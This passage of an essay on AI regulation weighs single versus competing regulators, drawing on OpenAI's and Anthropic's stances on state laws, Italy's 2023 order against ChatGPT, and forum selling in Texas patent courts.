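AI companies would mostly prefer one forum and one set of rules. In response to the eight suits, OpenAI said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". In March 2025 it had asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected that July, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

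A company may want a single regulator without wanting a weak one, but the federal enforcer proposed has usually been the FTC, which has limited power to fine. The company's reaction to a strong single regulator would be better evidence of what it wants. Its response to the FRONTIER Act, which includes daily penalties, would be a partial test.

### Can competition between forums raise standards?

Competition between authorities can raise protection as well as lower it. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' data, when no other country had acted. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, during which the EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT. When OpenAI restored access, it added an age check for Italian users and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data for training. One strict authority had changed the product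 well beyond Italy. It could act at once only because OpenAI had no European headquarters yet. If Ireland's authority had been in the lead, Italy's would have needed its cooperation or had to use short-lived emergency powers.

The objections to Ireland's draft decisions are another example. Authorities with a stake in the outcome raised fines above what a single regulator would have set, but they did so through a shared procedure rather than by opening rival cases.

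Competition can also favour whoever chooses, at the expense of accuracy. In *Forum Selling* (2016), the law professors Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly argued that some American courts had competed for patent cases by making their procedures friendly to plaintiffs. In 2015, one federal district in rural Texas received more than 40% of the country's new patent suits. Some judges there had been reluctant to end weak cases early, which put more pressure on defendants to settle.

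When companies can choose their regulator, as banks did with their charters, regulators competing for them have a reason to be lenient. Courts competing for claimants have a reason to favor claimants instead. State attorneys general have less choice of court than patent owners because they sue in their own states' courts and cannot look for a friendlier state. Local juries may still be hostile to a distant technology company, and an elected attorney general gains more from a large penalty than from an accurate one.

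In 2017 the Supreme Court ended most of the flow of patent suits to Texas by limiting them mainly to places where the defendant is incorporated or has a regular place of business. A similar rule for state attorneys general could require Iowa to enforce its own consumer law in a California or Delaware court. OpenAI would then avoid the Iowa jury it may fear and could face one from its home state instead.
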